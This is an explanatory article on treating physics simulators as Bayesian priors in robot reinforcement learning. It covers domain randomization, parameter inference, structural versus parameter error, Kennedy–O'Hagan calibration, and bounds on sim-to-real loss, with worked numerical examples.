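# Simulators as priors for real-world reinforcement learning

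## What does it mean to use a simulator as a prior?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Most such methods need far more trials than a physical machine can supply, so engineers often run most of the trials in a simulator, a program that predicts the result of each action at little expense but with some error. This training builds in assumptions about what actions will do before the program acts in the real world. In statistics, a belief held before seeing the evidence is called a prior, and Bayesian statistics gives rules for revising it as evidence comes in. Using a simulator as a prior means treating its predictions as a useful starting belief that real trials can correct.

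### The basic terms, on one robot arm

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught a seven-jointed robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target that changed with each attempt. They did all of the training in simulation and ran tests both in simulation and on a real arm.

The *state* describes the situation at one instant. Here it consists of 52 numbers, which give the positions and velocities of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the position, orientation and motion of the puck. An *action* is a command, in this case a target angle for each of the seven joints. Every step earns a *reward*, which Peng and colleagues set at 0 when the puck lay within 7 centimetres of the target and at −1 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state; theirs was a neural network. The *return*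 is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring the discount, an attempt in which the puck takes 60 steps to reach the target and then stays there has a return of −60. The aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

A *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state, or from a given state and action. A puck just short of the target and one at the far edge of the table both receive a reward of −1, but the nearer puck has a higher value because fewer penalties remain. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, such as how far the puck slides when the gripper nudges its left side.

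The probability of a whole attempt, written as a trajectory $\tau$ of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, is a product of these pieces:

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

At each step, the policy $\pi$ supplies one factor and the physics of the table supplies the other. Training in simulation replaces the real physics with an approximation and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish two consequences of this replacement. One is the mismatch between the simulated and real systems. The other is the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. Both are called the sim-to-real gap, but a sufficiently robust policy may do equally well in two systems that behave rather differently.

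### Why real trials are scarce

Each puck-pushing policy learned from about 100 million simulated steps, which took roughly eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. The real arm acts about 25 times a second, so the same experience would have taken more than 46 days of uninterrupted pushing, plus the time someone needs to put the puck back. Peng and colleagues ran between 10 and 28 trials per policy on the real arm.

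Those proportions are typical of robotics. In *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018) cite a project in which robots learned grasping from about 800,000 real attempts. The project took two months with 6 to 14 arms working in parallel, and they doubt that anyone could do the same with a farm of humanoids. Real robots also break, and a learner that explores will sometimes damage the robot or its surroundings. A simulated robot can fall over without damaging anything, and current simulators run thousands of copies at once on graphics processors.

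Simulated trials yield predictions about real performance, and the puck experiment shows how much the accuracy of those predictions can vary. The best policy, which had a memory of recent states and actions, succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts and 89% of 28 real ones. A version without memory succeeded in 83% of simulated attempts and 67% of 12 real ones. Both had trained with domain randomization, meaning across many simulators whose masses, frictions, delays and other parameters the researchers drew at random from chosen ranges. A memoryless policy trained on a single fixed simulator succeeded in 51% of simulated tests with varied physics, but failed all 10 trials on the real arm. The real samples are small, and the 67% in particular could easily be off by ten points or more. Still, the simulated success rate was nearly exact for the best policy and far too high for the one trained on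 a single simulator, and it took real trials to discover this.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let $\theta$ be a policy's true success rate on the real arm. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ spreads probability over the possible values of $\theta$ before any real trial. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the observed results $D$ for each candidate value. The *posterior* is the revised belief, and Bayes' theorem gives it as the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

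$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Suppose the simulator predicts 90% success, and the real arm then succeeds in 4 trials out of 10. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The likelihood of four successes and six failures is proportional to $\theta^4(1-\theta)^6$. A convenient prior for this problem is the beta distribution, which enters the calculation as if someone had already watched a certain number of successes and failures. Call the total of those imaginary trials $n_0$, the effective prior size: the number of real trials that the simulator's prediction is worth. A 90% prediction then contributes $0.9\,n_0$ successes, and the posterior mean is

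$$\frac{0.9\,n_0 + 4}{n_0 + 10}$$

This is a weighted average of the simulator's 90% and the arm's 40%, with the simulator's share equal to $n_0/(n_0+10)$.

| Effective prior size | Simulator's share of the estimate | Posterior mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials | 91% | 85.5% |
| 10 trials | 50% | 65% |
| 2 trials | 17% | 48% |

The real data are identical in every row. Suppose the engineers also have an older controller with a well-established success rate of 60%. They will keep the simulator-trained policy if they count the simulator's prediction as 10 or 100 trials, but go back to the old controller if they count it as 2. The choice changes at about 7 trials. The conclusion therefore depends on how much weight they give the simulator, and neither the predicted 90% success rate nor the 4 successes in 10 real trials determines that weight.

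The weight given to a simulator prior has to reflect the simulator's accuracy, not the number of simulated runs. Peng and colleagues measured each simulated success rate over 100 attempts and could have run a million. More runs would measure the policy's performance in the simulator more precisely, but they wouldn't show how closely the simulator resembles the table in the laboratory. Choosing the weight well is a separate problem.

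Giving the simulator's prediction some weight usually helps, because small samples can mislead. If a policy with a true success rate of 90% happens to fail its first two trials, the estimate without a prior is 0%. With a prior prediction of 90%, weighted as 10 trials, the estimate is 75%. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count among the main advantages of the approach that a prior softens the effect of a finite sample and prevents overly rapid convergence. When the simulator is wrong, the prior also makes the estimate slower to correct.

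### Where the idea came from

Researchers were combining poor models with a few real trials before it was common to call the model a prior. In *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006) reported near-optimal performance on a real system using "only a crude model and a small number of real-life trials". An inaccurate model could evidently be useful when combined with some real experience.

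Cutler and How (2015), in *Efficient reinforcement learning for robots using informative simulated priors*, made the idea explicitly Bayesian. They built on PILCO, an algorithm that learns a dynamics model from real data and then searches for a policy inside that model. PILCO represents the dynamics as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The distribution is defined by a mean function, which serves as the first guess, and a measure of similarity between inputs, which determines how far each observation's influence extends. PILCO ordinarily sets the mean change in state to zero, so the first guess is that the robot's actions have no effect. Cutler and How replaced this zero mean with a function learned from a simulator. The model's predictions then follow the data near real observations and revert to the simulator far from them, so the simulator guides the policy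 search in regions the robot has not yet visited.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that a very simple simulator was enough to reduce PILCO's need for data on a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must swing up or hold upright. I think this is partly because PILCO's prior without a simulator is a guess of no motion, which even a rough account of gravity easily improves on.

### The forms a simulator prior can take

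In the strict Bayesian sense described by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, using a prior means that the designer expresses prior information as a probability distribution and updates it by the standard rules of inference. The update also requires a likelihood, which connects the distribution to real observations. Simulated knowledge reaches real machines in at least six forms, and several of them lack the distribution, the likelihood, or both.

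A distribution over physical parameters is the closest to a textbook prior. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of a simulated puck, which they drew from between 0.1 and 0.4 kilograms (the real one weighed about 0.2). They used this distribution to vary the training and never updated it with real data. However, the policy with a memory could infer how the puck behaved from the last few movements, which amounts to learned, implicit updating within a single attempt.

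Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, start from the same sort of distribution and carry the Bayesian calculation through to an approximate posterior. Their prior is over whole dynamics models. To draw one, they pick random values for the physical parameters, run the simulator with them, and add a random function from a Gaussian process to represent effects the simulator leaves out. The likelihood models each real measurement as the true next state plus Gaussian noise. Exact inference is intractable, so they approximate the posterior with a set of neural networks. On a radio-controlled car learning to park in reverse, the method needed about half as many real episodes as the same learner without the simulator prior. With the prior, the car drove close to the target in the first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. Without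 it, the car did not move in the first episode and was driving away from the target in the tenth.

A dynamics model can be a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, but only if it includes uncertainty. A single simulator that returns one next state for each action gives only a point prediction, so there is no distribution to update with Bayes' theorem.

A table of predicted performance stores a score for each candidate policy and leaves out the dynamics. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe Intelligent Trial & Error, an algorithm that uses a simulator to compile about 15,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. The simulated scores become the mean function of a Gaussian process, so each real trial corrects the scores of the tested gait and similar ones. The robot adapted to a missing or shortened leg in under two minutes and fewer than a dozen trials, even though the simulator modelled an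 intact robot. This too is a strict prior, with the structure of the 90% example repeated over thousands of policies whose scores are correlated.

For value functions, the prior used in practice is usually simpler than the strict theoretical version. *Inferential Induction* (2020) defines belief as a probability measure over possible decision processes, and the value of a policy as its average value under that belief. A simulator usually provides a trained critic network that outputs one number for each state and action, with no measure of uncertainty.

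A simulator-trained policy is normally a prior in the loose sense as well. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) uses "prior policy" for a network trained in simulation and then trained further on real robots. The network's initial weights hold the knowledge gained in simulation. Training on real data then changes those weights without using a likelihood or posterior, and the influence of the starting point depends on factors such as the learning rate and the number of updates. These settings play the role of $n_0$, though no one sets $n_0$ explicitly, and careless choices can erase what the network learned in simulation.

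Stored transitions, the last form, are records of simulated steps kept in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a learning algorithm samples its training data. They are closer to a prior in the strict sense than they look. In the 90% example, a prior equivalent to 10 trials has the same effect as adding nine successes and one failure to the log of real results. For a learner that only counts outcomes, mixing in simulated trials can therefore be exact Bayesian updating. The equivalence does not hold for a neural network, but the share of simulated data in each batch still acts as a weight on the simulator. As and colleagues gradually reduce that share to zero, whereas in the beta calculation it shrinks only as fast as real trials accumulate. Cutler, Walsh and How (2015), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning via Multifidelity Simulators*, identify the underlying difficulty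 as deciding when and how to trust samples from an imperfect simulator.

A strict prior can still be wrong. If the distribution over puck masses stops at 0.4 kilograms, a one-kilogram puck has a prior probability of zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so the posterior will stay within the original range however many times the arm pushes that puck. A prior is misspecified when it gives little or no probability to how the real system behaves.

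## In what ways are simulators wrong, and which errors can data correct?

The 0.4-kilogram limit on the puck's mass is easy to fix, because the engineers can widen the range and use data from real pushes to find the right value. Other simulator errors can't be fixed this way, because no setting of the simulator reproduces the real machine's behavior. Both kinds of error occur in almost every part of a simulated robot, and real data affect them differently.

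### Where the gap comes from

Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. When a gripper closes on an object, both surfaces deform, the friction between them changes with their relative speed, and the contact switches between sticking, slipping and separating. To run fast, simulators use simplified models, such as contact at isolated points or surfaces joined by springs and dampers. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the resulting errors, including internal forces that do not exist in reality and objects that slip unexpectedly from the real gripper. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) cites the driving simulator CARLA, which renders detailed street scenes but captures changes in tyre-road friction poorly, so policies trained in it become unstable on slippery roads.

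Actuators, the motors and gears that turn commands into motion, also differ from their simulated versions. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, gears have play, and very small commands may produce no motion. A motor's maximum torque also scales with battery voltage, which falls under heavy load, in the cold and as the battery ages. A legged robot therefore has less torque available when it pushes off hard, which is when it needs the most. Few simulators model the battery, partly because its behaviour depends on its recent history.

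Delay matters because a robot keeps moving while a command is on its way. The puck-pushing arm acts once every 40 milliseconds. If its gripper moves at half a metre per second, then after a one-step delay it is two centimetres from the position the policy used to choose the command. Real networks also lose messages, and many robots respond to a long interruption by slowing to a safe stop. Simulators almost never include that fallback, so the policy isn't trained to handle it.

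Real sensors have structured errors that simulators often leave out. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, loses readings along the edges of objects, and its accuracy varies with distance and surface, but many simulators add Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. Simulators built for speed also tend to render images as an ideal pinhole camera would record them, without lens flare or the skew that appears when a moving camera reads out its image row by row. A drone trained on these images will receive skewed images unlike any in its training when it turns fast in the real world.

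Simulators also make errors that don't involve the robot's hardware. They advance time in small steps, and the resulting errors can accumulate over a long task. They may calculate the reward from exact collision data that no real sensor provides. Simulated people usually follow simple scripts.

### Parameter error and structural error

A falling ball shows the difference between the two kinds of error. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, considers a ball that starts at height 8 with a downward speed of 1, under gravity of 10 and some air drag. The computer model ignores drag and predicts the height after time $x$ as $8 + v_0 x - \tfrac{g}{2}x^2$, where the initial velocity $v_0$ and gravity $g$ are adjustable parameters.

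With both parameters at their true values, this formula predicts that the ball lands after 1.17 time units at a speed of 12.7. With drag, the ball actually lands after 1.52 units at a speed of 6.9. Lowering $g$ to 5.6 corrects the predicted landing time, but the predicted landing speed of 9.5 is still much too high. The estimate of gravity is also too low by almost half. No values of $v_0$ and $g$ reproduce the whole fall.

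Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, turn the distinction into a formula. From here on, let $\theta$ stand for the simulator's parameters and $\theta^p$ for their true physical values. Near those values, the difference between reality and simulation under conditions $x$ is approximately

$$\delta(x,\theta) = \alpha(x) + b(x)^{\top}(\theta - \theta^p)$$

The product on the right is the parameter error, where $b(x)$ measures how strongly an error in each parameter affects the prediction. When $\theta = \theta^p$, the parameter error is zero and only the structural error $\alpha(x)$ remains. For the falling ball, the structural error is the effect of the missing drag.

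The same physical source can produce either kind of error:

| Source | Parameter error | Structural error |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The coefficient is 0.3 in the simulator and 0.5 in reality | Real friction changes with speed, but the simulator uses one constant |
| Motor | The torque limit is too high | The real limit drops under load, but the simulator has no battery |
| Delay | The fixed delay is too short | The real delay varies, but the simulator allows only a fixed one |
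| Depth camera | The simulated noise is too small | Real readings disappear at edges, but the simulator only adds noise |

The boundary between structural error and parameter error depends on what users can adjust in the simulator. Adding a battery model turns some structural error into parameter error, but leaves more quantities to estimate. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, also counts software bugs and numerical solution errors as structural error. Structural error is often deliberate. People commonly prefer simple models to complex ones and accept some loss of accuracy, as *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) notes.

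### Domain randomization as a prior over parameters

Domain randomization, which Peng and colleagues used for the puck, is a way of dealing with parameter error. Given a distribution $p(\theta)$ over the parameters, the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return across simulators drawn from it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

Here $J(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\theta$. The distribution $p(\theta)$ is the prior, and engineers often set its ranges by hand. If a policy then fails on the robot, they informally update the prior by changing the ranges and train again.

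A wide prior protects against surprises but can make the task much harder. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) compared two tasks for a simulated arm, with a friction coefficient anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0. In the pushing task, the arm could reach the whole table and correct its mistakes, and a policy trained on the full range did remarkably well. In the sliding task, the arm usually had only one chance to send a puck to a target beyond its reach, and training on the full range gave very poor results.

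Elementary mechanics explains the difference. A puck launched at speed $v$ slides a distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Reaching a target half a metre away takes about 1.0 metre per second at $\mu = 0.1$ and 3.1 metres per second at $\mu = 1.0$. A launch speed suited to $\mu = 0.3$ would send the puck 1.5 metres at $\mu = 0.1$ and 15 centimetres at $\mu = 1.0$. No single launch speed works across this range, so the policy needs information about the actual friction before it acts.

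Theoretical guarantees for this kind of training require a strong assumption about the prior. *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback* (Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott, 2019) shows that a learner can find a near-optimal policy without seeing any real rewards, using real observations only to identify its environment. The result requires that the parameters of the real world and of every simulator be drawn independently from the same distribution. It also requires that all these environments share the same state transitions and differ only in observations and rewards, so it doesn't cover a real world with different physics. The guarantee is for average performance over the real worlds that might be drawn, so the policy could still fail in a particular laboratory.

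### Inferring the parameters from real behaviour

BayesSim replaces the hand-tuned range with a posterior calculated from real trajectories. The difficulty is the likelihood, because a complex simulator can generate motions without providing a formula for their probabilities. Ramos and colleagues get around this by learning the inverse relationship from examples:

1. Draw many parameter settings from the prior, run the simulator with each, and record the resulting trajectories.
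2. Reduce each trajectory to a few summary numbers, such as the mean and variance of the changes in state and how strongly those changes align with the actions.
3. Train a model to take these summaries as input and return a probability distribution over $\theta$, written as a mixture of Gaussians. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the settings that actually produced each trajectory.
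4. Enter the summary of the real trajectories. The output is an approximate posterior, which then replaces the original range in domain randomization.

If step 1 draws its settings from a distribution other than the intended prior, a final reweighting corrects for this. Because the output is a mixture, it can represent several explanations at once. In a test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the pole's length and mass were both unknown. A longer, lighter pole can behave much like a shorter, heavier one, and the posterior represented both possibilities.

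In the sliding task, BayesSim's posterior gave the true friction value about ten times the probability density it had under the uniform prior, and the policy trained on this posterior earned higher rewards near that value. For the pole, the density at the true mass rose about fivefold, but the density at the true length hardly changed. A major limitation is that the "real" trajectories came from the same simulators, run with the true parameters. The experiments therefore show that the method can correct parameter error, but they don't test how it behaves under structural error.

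Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar inference while the robot is moving. It trains a controller for a four-legged robot in two stages, both in simulation. In the first stage, the policy receives the robot's state and an eight-number summary of the current physics. An encoder network computes this summary from 17 quantities that the simulator can supply exactly, covering the load on the robot, its motor strength, friction and the height of the ground. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

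Those 17 quantities aren't available on a real robot, so the second stage trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight-number summary from the last half second of states and actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the correct summary for every example. If a robot carries a heavy load, its joints respond differently to the same commands, and the module learns to associate that response with the summary for a heavy load. On the real robot, the network weights stay fixed. The module updates its estimate about ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

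This is close to Bayesian inference, although the method has no explicit posterior. Because the network is trained to minimize squared error, its ideal output is the posterior mean of the summary, with the randomized simulators as the prior and the last half second as the data, but it gives no measure of uncertainty. The summary need not match the true physics, as long as it leads the policy to a suitable action. For a soft surface that the simulator cannot represent, the module might still produce a usable summary if walking on it resembles walking with weak motors. But the module has learned only from simulated histories, so it may give a poor answer when the real history resembles none of them.

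### When the truth lies outside the range

Suppose the arm pushes the one-kilogram puck with a force of one newton, without friction, and measures the acceleration with a standard error of 1 metre per second squared. The prior still allows no mass above 0.4 kilograms. The true acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, but a mass of 0.4 kilograms would give 2.5, and a mass of 0.3 kilograms would give 3.3. Both are too high, but 2.5 is closer, so each push multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 over 0.3 by about five on average. After ten pushes, the odds are typically around nine million to one. The posterior then puts almost all its probability close to 0.4 kilograms, although the true mass is 2.5 times as large.

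The same thing happens in general. Wilkinson, in *Inference for misspecified models*, contrasts two cases. If some parameter setting generates data exactly as reality does, the posterior normally concentrates on that setting as data accumulate, and the influence of the prior fades. If no setting does, the posterior still concentrates, but on

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} D_{KL}(G, F_{\theta})$$

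where $G$ is the real distribution of the data and $F_\theta$ is the simulated one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much less probable the real data are, on average, under the simulator than under their true distribution. The posterior therefore settles on the least bad simulator and becomes confident in it. The narrowing measures how clearly this simulator beats its rivals, and gives no indication of how well it matches reality.

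This result applies to exact Bayesian inference. A learned approximation such as BayesSim may do worse on data the simulator cannot produce, because the model that computes the posterior was not trained on such data.

Widening the range solves the puck problem, since some mass fits the data. It does nothing for structural error. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied this with an example simple enough to check by hand. A machine converts effort $x$ into work. The simulator describes an ideal machine whose output is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is its efficiency without losses. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces

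$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

so the true value of $\beta$, the slope at very low effort, is 0.65. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates that result from fitting the ideal machine to noisy measurements of the real one. The posterior standard deviations are in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
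|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 measurements and more than 6 after 91. In the right-hand column, it ends up 17 standard deviations away. One estimate in the low-effort column, 0.656, is close to the truth by chance, and further measurements move the estimate away again. The fitting procedure can adjust only the efficiency, so it lowers the efficiency to account for the friction losses.

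The table also shows a sign of model error that engineers can check for without knowing the truth. If the ideal machine were right, all three ranges of effort would give the same efficiency. But with 91 measurements, the middle and right-hand estimates differ by about three times their combined uncertainty. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) treats such incompatible estimates from different parts of the data as evidence that the model is wrong. For a robot, engineers could fit friction separately to slow and fast motions and compare the estimates.

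A wrong parameter value can still be useful. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The ideal machine ignores friction, so it predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency of 0.65 and 3.4 with the limiting estimate from the middle column, 0.565. The biased value would be the better choice here for reinforcement learning, which usually aims to predict the effects of actions. But a biased value won't always predict better outside the fitted range. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and later cools with it. A simplified model fitted to the early heating predicts a maximum temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real maximum is 12.2, at time 2.24.

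### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to stop the parameters from absorbing every error. In its basic form, their model of an observation $z$ under conditions $x$ is

$$z = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the simulator's prediction and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy term $\delta(x)$ is an unknown function representing the simulator error that remains even at the best parameter setting. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior and estimated it together with $\theta$. The random function that Treven and colleagues add to their car simulator serves the same purpose. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that without a discrepancy term, calibration adjusts the parameters to fit the data even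 when the model's structure is wrong.

Adding the term to the simple-machine model makes the posterior for the efficiency much wider. Extra data no longer narrow it around a wrong value, though it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions improve more clearly. At an effort of 1.5, within the range of the measurements, they are good and get better with more data. At an effort of 6, more data do not help, because all the measurements are at 4 or below and contain no information about the discrepancy that far out. The prediction there falls back on the calibrated simulator.

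The efficiency remains uncertain because a change in the discrepancy can offset a change in the efficiency. At efforts of 2 and 4, the real machine produces 1.18 and 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with discrepancies of −0.12 and −0.43 matches both values, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with discrepancies of +0.18 and +0.17. For any efficiency, some discrepancy function makes the sum exactly right, so even unlimited, noiseless data could not determine which efficiency is correct. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. Wilkinson points out that the prior then continues to influence the posterior however much data arrive, and that a Gaussian process prior is too complex for anyone to fully understand that influence.

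The choice has to come from knowledge about the error. An efficiency of 0.50 would require the machine to produce more work than an ideal one, which friction cannot cause. O'Hagan uses this kind of knowledge by requiring the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to become increasingly negative as effort rises. The slope condition does the most to determine the efficiency, because the real curve has a slope of 0.65 at zero effort, so the discrepancy has zero slope there only if the efficiency is 0.65. Li and Xiong make the parameters identifiable by fixing the average structural error over chosen regions in advance, with zero as the default. Different fixed values lead to different "true" parameters, however, so a bad choice leads to a bad estimate.

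How much it matters if calibration confuses parameter errors with model discrepancy depends on what the simulator is for. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) finds that Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration can give unreasonable parameter values and yet predict the physical response more reliably. An engineer who wants to predict motions similar to those already recorded can therefore tolerate some confusion. The confusion becomes a problem when the policy moves to new speeds or loads, where there is no data to support the discrepancy correction and predictions depend on the parameters. Measuring several outputs under varied conditions helps to separate the two errors, because a wrong mass affects many motions in a related way that an unrelated discrepancy is unlikely to match.

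### Why policy search finds the errors

The errors discussed so far are those a simulator makes under given conditions. Reinforcement learning searches for conditions that produce high simulated reward, so it favours policies whose performance the simulator overestimates.

As an example, 1,000 candidate policies would each earn a return of 50 on the real robot, and the simulator's predictions have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The policy that looks best in simulation will have a predicted return of about 82, but it will earn 50. With only 10 candidates, the highest prediction would be about 65. The bias comes entirely from picking the maximum, because the simulator is right on average about each policy. Errors for similar policies are usually correlated, which reduces the effect, but a neural network can represent far more than 1,000 policies.

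Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, call this simulation optimization bias. They analyse a learner that trains on $n$ simulators drawn from $p(\theta)$. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy over those $n$ simulators, $J(\pi)$ its average over the whole distribution, and $\hat\pi_n$ the policy that maximizes $\hat J_n$. Then

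$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi}\hat J_n(\pi)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\hat\pi_n)\right]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because, in every draw of $n$ simulators, the maximum is at least as high as the truly best policy's score, which is correct on average. The right-hand one holds because no policy can outperform the best one. The chosen policy's predicted return is therefore too high on average, or at best exact. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows. Their algorithm uses this by comparing a candidate policy with others optimized on newly drawn simulators. It keeps adding simulators until it can bound, with a chosen level of confidence, how much better another policy might do.

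This procedure treats the real world as another draw from $p(\theta)$, much as Zhong and colleagues do. Structural error violates that assumption because all the simulators share the flaw. If a contact model creates forces that do not exist, a walking policy may learn to gain speed from them, and its gait will be fast in a thousand simulators with different masses. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well by exploiting such inaccuracies, and can also exploit false assumptions about how simulated people behave. Randomization removes tricks that need a particular mass or friction to work, but a trick that works at every setting will survive training, and the simulated returns will include its full benefit.

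## What does a wrong simulator do to the first decisions after deployment?

When a simulator-trained policy first runs on a real machine, no real data has corrected it yet, so the simulator's errors fully affect its choices. The harm depends on how quickly small errors add up over an attempt and on whether the policy's own actions will produce the data needed to correct them.

### How small errors add up

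Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state a standard result called the simulation lemma. An attempt lasts $H$ steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The simulator has the right rewards and starting state, but its predictions of the next state are slightly wrong. The per-step error $e$ limits how wrong they can be: for every state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most $e$. Let $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ be the best policy in the simulator, $\pi_{\text{real}}$ the best policy in reality, and $V_{\text{real}}$ the expected return in reality. Then

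$$V_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}}) \;\geq\; V_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{real}}) - 2H^2e$$

The proof begins with a single policy running in both systems. At each step, at most a fraction $e$ of the probability goes to the wrong next states, and a wrong state can change the remaining reward by at most $H$. Each step therefore adds at most $He$ to the difference between the two returns, and the $H$ steps together add at most $H^2e$.

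The rest of the proof gets from $\pi_{\text{real}}$ to $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ in three moves:

1. Run $\pi_{\text{real}}$ in the simulator instead of in reality. Its expected return falls by at most $H^2e$.
2. Switch to $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ inside the simulator. The return cannot fall, because $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is the best policy there.
3. Run $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ in reality. The return falls by at most another $H^2e$.

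With 50 steps, a per-step error of 0.001 limits the loss to 5 out of a possible 50. An error of 0.01 raises the limit to 50, which is already the maximum possible loss.

This is partly because the proof overcounts. It lets the simulator go astray with a fresh probability $e$ at every step, even in attempts where it has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability that the two systems still agree, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. For a single policy, the difference in return is then at most

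$$H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}$$

and the loss from using the simulator's best policy is at most twice that.

| Per-step error | Original limit on the loss, 50 steps | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.1 | none | none |

The single-policy formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, because one case reaches it exactly. Suppose a real machine stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the simulator gives it a 1% chance per step of dropping into a state with no reward. Over 50 steps, the machine's total reward is 50, but the expected total in the simulator is 39.5.

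Simulator errors matter less in tasks that only count success or failure at the end, since the whole attempt is worth at most 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which analyses agents that use a model to compare candidate actions, bounds the error in the predicted score in this case by $He$, the number of steps times the per-step error. With 50 steps and a per-step error of 0.001, each predicted success rate is within 5 percentage points of the true rate. The agent will then choose the best candidate whenever its true success rate is more than 10 points above the others.

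The lemma is still hard to apply to a robot, because its measure of error is very strict. Suppose the simulated and real positions of a puck both have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. For $e$ to be 0.001, the two average positions have to be within about 0.0025 millimetres of each other. If neither system has any noise, any difference between the positions makes $e$ equal to 1. The limit also has to hold in every state, including those the robot never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version that measures the model's error only on the data used to train it, and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. On the first day of deployment, there is no real data on which to measure that error. The lemma is more useful for showing that the possible loss grows with the square of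 the attempt's length than for certifying a particular simulator.

### Overrated and underrated actions

Two simulator errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Suppose a robot has an old grasp with a well-established success rate of 60% and a new grasp known only from simulation. The engineers count the simulator's prediction as 10 real trials, and the robot always uses the grasp with the higher estimate. (These numbers are invented.)

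If the simulator predicts that the new grasp will succeed 80% of the time but it actually succeeds 40% of the time, the robot starts with the new grasp. After $n$ trials its estimate is on average $(8+0.4n)/(10+n)$, which drops below the old grasp's 60% once $n$ passes 10. The robot then goes back to the old grasp, after about two more failures than the old grasp would have had.

If the simulator predicts a 40% success rate for the new grasp and the true rate is 80%, the robot never tries it. The old grasp keeps succeeding 60% of the time, as expected, so the data contain no sign of the error. Over 1,000 attempts, the error causes about 200 avoidable failures.

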